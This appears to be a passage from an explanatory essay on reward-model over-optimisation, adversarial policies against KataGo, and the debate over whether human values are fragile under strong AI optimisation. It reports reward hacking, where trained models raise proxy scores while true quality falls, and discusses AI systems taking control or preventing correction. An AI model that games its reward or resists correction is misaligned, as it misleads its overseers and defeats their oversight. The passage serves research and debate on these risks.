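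With d = √KL, the gain in true quality, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas, quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

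Larger proxies postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and β fell smoothly. Under the best-of-n formula, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at a distance of α/(2β) = 2.5, after about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Halving β doubles both the distance and the gain, though best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers to reach the new peak.

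More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not make the decline start sooner. A penalty on KL divergence acted much like stopping early and did not give better quality at the same divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues connect α with random, thin-tailed error, because such error makes quality rise more slowly than the score but cannot make it fall. They attribute most of the decline in quality, and therefore β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping. Optimisation therefore moves answers away from the training data and towards those the proxy scores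 highest.

The large reward model was correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the errors real judges sometimes make by preferring an answer that only looks good.

### Whether staying close to the original model is enough

Developers often limit a new model's KL divergence from the original, hoping that the reward model stays accurate on similar answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails if the scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can then score much higher with very little KL divergence, even if its answers are no better. Suppose the original model has a 1/t² chance of giving an answer with score t, and a new model has a 1/t chance. The average score rises by about 1, however large t is, but the KL divergence is only about (log t − 1)/t, which is 0.036 for t = 100 and 0.0008 for t = 10,000.

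The researchers then tested two open reward models. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. A language model that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in average score, so this would be an inefficient way to exploit the reward model. The researchers caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

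### Over-optimisation since 2022

The same rise and fall appears in methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Adjusting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They found that it grows roughly as

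√(min(log M, KL))

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Once KL passes log M, the comparisons provide no more information about preferences to guide further optimisation. The researchers tested the effect of M with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely, although a formula with log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. √(log M) grows by only 40% over that range, so 500 times as much data gives a fairly small improvement.

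*Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a reward based on written scoring criteria. A medical model's true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell to about 28% by step 600 while its reward rose to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

True quality does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon during training. Of 320 test questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on four. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the reward rose.

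An inaccurate score does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common.

### Opponents that search for mistakes in Go

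In the board game Go, nobody disputes who won, so researchers don't need a model to stand in for the true score. KataGo is an open-source program that plays better than any human. Like Stockfish, it combines search with a neural network that evaluates positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary learned to steer games towards positions with a group of stones in a closed loop, which KataGo misjudged until it was too late to save the stones. The attack could win even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs, so other programs shared the weakness.

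KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how much this helped by training an earlier adversary further, after which it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The original attack had won more often against a KataGo without this training, so the extra training seems to have made attacks harder. But KataGo still did not evaluate loops correctly in general, although people find the positions easy.

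A program can therefore be superhuman in ordinary games and still make errors that an opponent can repeatedly find. The Go results are weaker evidence about optimisation without an opponent, because the adversary was trained specifically to find KataGo's mistakes.

### The argument that human values are fragile

These measurements bear on an older argument about advanced AI, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has roughly four premises:

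1. What people value has many parts, and nobody can write them all down.
2. The values an AI system ends up with will therefore differ somewhat from human values.
3. Strong optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a future with almost nothing worth having.
4. People will not be able to correct the system in time.

In a standard example, a powerful system values pleasant experiences but has no equivalent of boredom. It finds the best single experience and fills the universe with copies of it.

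Katja Grace, who studies the long-term effects of AI, questioned the argument in 2019 by comparing values with faces. A programmer who tried to describe a face by hand might forget the nostrils, but a network that learns from photographs does not. Its faces are imperfect, but most are very facelike. Grace expected learned values to have similarly mild errors, and thought a future shaped by them might still be wonderful. She also doubted that people would have only one chance to get the values right.

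### Missing parts and wrong weights

Whether leaving out one part of what matters ruins everything depends partly on whether more of the other parts can make up for it. Suppose a good future has ten parts, and a maximiser divides ten units of resources among them. Total value could be the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, so that parts can substitute for one another, or the product of the amounts, so that a zero anywhere makes the total zero. In both cases the best division gives each part one unit. The table shows how much value is lost if the maximiser leaves out one part or gives it half its proper weight (for the product, the weight is an exponent).

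| How the parts combine | One part left out | One weight halved |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 5% | 1% |
| Product | 100% | 16% |

The argument from omission thus works only if some parts of value cannot replace one another. Arguably, for example, nothing else can make up for a lack of consciousness in a life. Grace's reply depends on learned errors being more like wrong weights than missing parts. Experiments have found both kinds of error. GPT-4o learned roughly the right weights for choosing flats and for other choices, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks used only the simplest factor. The other factors were redundant in the training data, however, and examples in which they pointed to a different answer could have exposed the mistake.

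The calculation also assumes that the maximiser only divides up familiar goods. Strong optimisation might instead find new kinds of outcome that the learned values score wrongly.

### Close by which measure

Critics of Grace's argument replied that "close to human values" has no meaning without a measure of distance. Two sets of values may look similar to people but lie far apart in a network's internal representation, or the reverse. Distance between mathematical functions also depends on how it is measured. The polynomial that nearly matched sin x inside the training range was far from it outside.

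One defender of Grace's position answered that machine learning is good at learning suitable measures of distance, citing its success with images and speech. The critic replied that a network can predict images very well without grouping them as people do, and that nobody knows how to check whether a network groups them that way. They disagreed partly about the standard of proof. The defender wanted to predict what would probably happen, while the critic wanted a guarantee of safety, as an engineer would before building a record-breaking bridge.

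Another critic argued that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so it is undefined until someone specifies what changes and what stays fixed. A small error in the goals of an all-powerful maximiser may have very different consequences from the same error in one of many systems that people can still modify.

A later exchange made this more precise by asking when the outcome that is best under the wrong values is still nearly best under the right ones. Suppose the loss in true value near the best outcome is

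loss = ½ × (100a² + 0.01b²)

where a and b measure how far the actual outcome is from the best one in two respects. If the wrong values shift b by 1, the loss is 0.005. If they shift a by 1, it is 50. Value is then fragile to one error and robust to another of the same size. The formula holds only near the best outcome, though, and the traditional argument is mostly about outcomes far away from it.

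### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Another weakness of Grace's comparison is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser would look for the image with the highest possible face score. Critics noted that when researchers adjust an image to make part of an ordinary network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and meaningless fine patterns.

The reward-model experiments are directly relevant to this premise. When n is 1, best-of-n sampling gives a typical output of the language model. As n grows, the output gets closer to the one with the highest proxy score, and its true quality eventually falls. A learned score that works well on typical outputs can therefore be a poor target for strong optimisation.

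Zack M. Davis makes a similar distinction in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). Davis accepts that learning makes a system less likely to leave out one part of human values. But a function that judges actions correctly almost every time may still be unsafe if a program uses it to search an enormous number of unusual possibilities. Davis concludes that the dispute may depend on how robust machine learning can become.

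The essay describes a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would keep producing "weird squiggles", special inputs on which a learned function departs from what its designers intended, and that no realistic increase in computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. Bubeck and Sellke's later theorem supports Christiano's guess about network size, but not his guess that adversarial training would work.

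Davis cites an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo as evidence for Christiano's side. They altered photographs to change the answers of adversarially trained networks, and people given a brief look at the altered photographs changed their answers too. Random alterations of the same size had no such effect. People therefore shared some of the networks' remaining weak points. Later evidence is more mixed, since the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

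A reader of the essay objected that adversarial training may not carry over to values, because it requires a list of permitted changes and the right answer for each altered case. For images, researchers can assume that a tiny change leaves the right answer the same. But a system that can rearrange much of the world can make much larger changes, and people may not know how good an unfamiliar outcome would be.

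### How strong the optimisation has to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that, for any two slightly different sets of values, a future optimised intensely for one is poor by the standards of the other. He separates this from the question of whether different people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Reflection might remove small psychological differences between people even if any remaining differences in their values had enormous consequences.

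Carlsmith thinks the usual example of a machine that wants only paperclips makes fragility seem more obvious than it is, because that goal is very different from human values. A closer comparison would be an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly distorted ideas of each. With ordinary effort and options, its behaviour might differ little from what people want. But extreme optimisation can break the correlation between its behaviour and what people want, as answer C did in the earlier example.

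Intelligence alone may not produce such optimisation. Carlsmith points out that a capable system doesn't have to maximise a single quantity, care only about outcomes, or want unlimited resources. If it could get 99% of what it wanted from a small share of resources, it would have much less reason to take the rest. Carlsmith also finds no strong argument for the common intuition that having many competing systems would make the future safer if none of them had human values.

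If values are fragile, a future run by people could be bad by an AI system's standards, just as a future run by the system could be bad by human standards. The system might take control regardless of fragility if doing so were easy, but if it would be difficult and risky, the choice may depend on how bad the system expects human control to be. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to share power could reduce the conflict.

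*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument about strong optimisation. It considers an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever policy scores best on a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the objective to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in this setting because causing a catastrophe takes skill, and an agent with suitably limited abilities produces good outcomes.

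The result depends heavily on the assumptions that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless and that the present situation is much better. Under those assumptions, a skilled agent with an arbitrary goal will almost certainly make things worse. People who accept them already accept much of the traditional argument, so the proof mainly clarifies what they must assume.

Experiments support only part of the premise about strong optimisation. True quality can fall, sometimes a long way, while a learned score rises, but the experiments do not show it falling to almost nothing. The medical model lost about three points from its peak, and Gao and colleagues' formulas predict unlimited losses only if they hold far beyond the tested range.

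### Correcting errors in time

Grace's second objection was that companies, political processes and individuals already pursue goals that differ from the common good, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them. An imperfect AI system might be no worse if people can correct it faster than its influence grows.

Developers can correct a reward model by collecting new human judgements on the answers the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, true quality ends up β × d × log k higher than with a single stage. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every stage. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*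 (2026), likewise describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

Both this estimate and KataGo's repeated retraining suggest that correction helps but does not remove the problem. In each case, though, people chose when to retrain and the model could not resist, so neither case tests the premise that a powerful system would prevent correction.

### What a preference for simple functions implies

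In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system's eventual preferences are hard to predict and might differ between two runs of the same training. A MIRI employee used a drawing to defend a similar view, arguing that many systems can pass the same tests, just as many shapes can touch the same few lines, and that most of those systems are not what the designer had in mind.

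Davis objected that this argument counts possible systems as if training were equally likely to produce any of them. Deep networks tend to learn simple functions, so most of the complicated possibilities hardly matter. Davis also cited evidence that training is fairly regular. Separate training runs often reach solutions connected by a path of equally good solutions, and networks trained on different data can develop similar internal representations. If the results were as unpredictable as the drawing suggests, it would be hard to explain why training on preferred answers works at all.

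MIRI staff replied that a simple function can still be the wrong one. One gave the analogy of tigers, which evolved coats that hide them from deer. Deer cannot tell orange from green, so nothing stopped the coats from becoming bright orange to human eyes. Training might likewise shape only the behaviour that developers test and leave other traits free to vary. The staff also argued that developers do not know which data would rule out every unwanted solution.

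Davis did not claim that this was easy, but disagreed about where the difficulty lies. Better data would not make the results of training predictable if training were chaotic. But if training reliably finds a simple function that fits the data, the main problem is choosing data for which that function is also the intended one.

The experiments on shortcuts partly support both sides. Shah and colleagues' networks consistently chose the simplest factor, so their behaviour was predictable, but they were wrong whenever that factor stopped matching the answer. Bench-Capon's networks learned a better rule when trained on better-chosen claims. A preference for simple functions therefore weakens the argument from the number of possible systems, but it gives no reason to expect the simplest function to match human values.

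Davis thinks training on human-written text helps because a network can absorb complicated patterns of human behaviour without anyone having to list them. Davis expects the risk to grow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to do the wrong thing from a wrongly specified reward.
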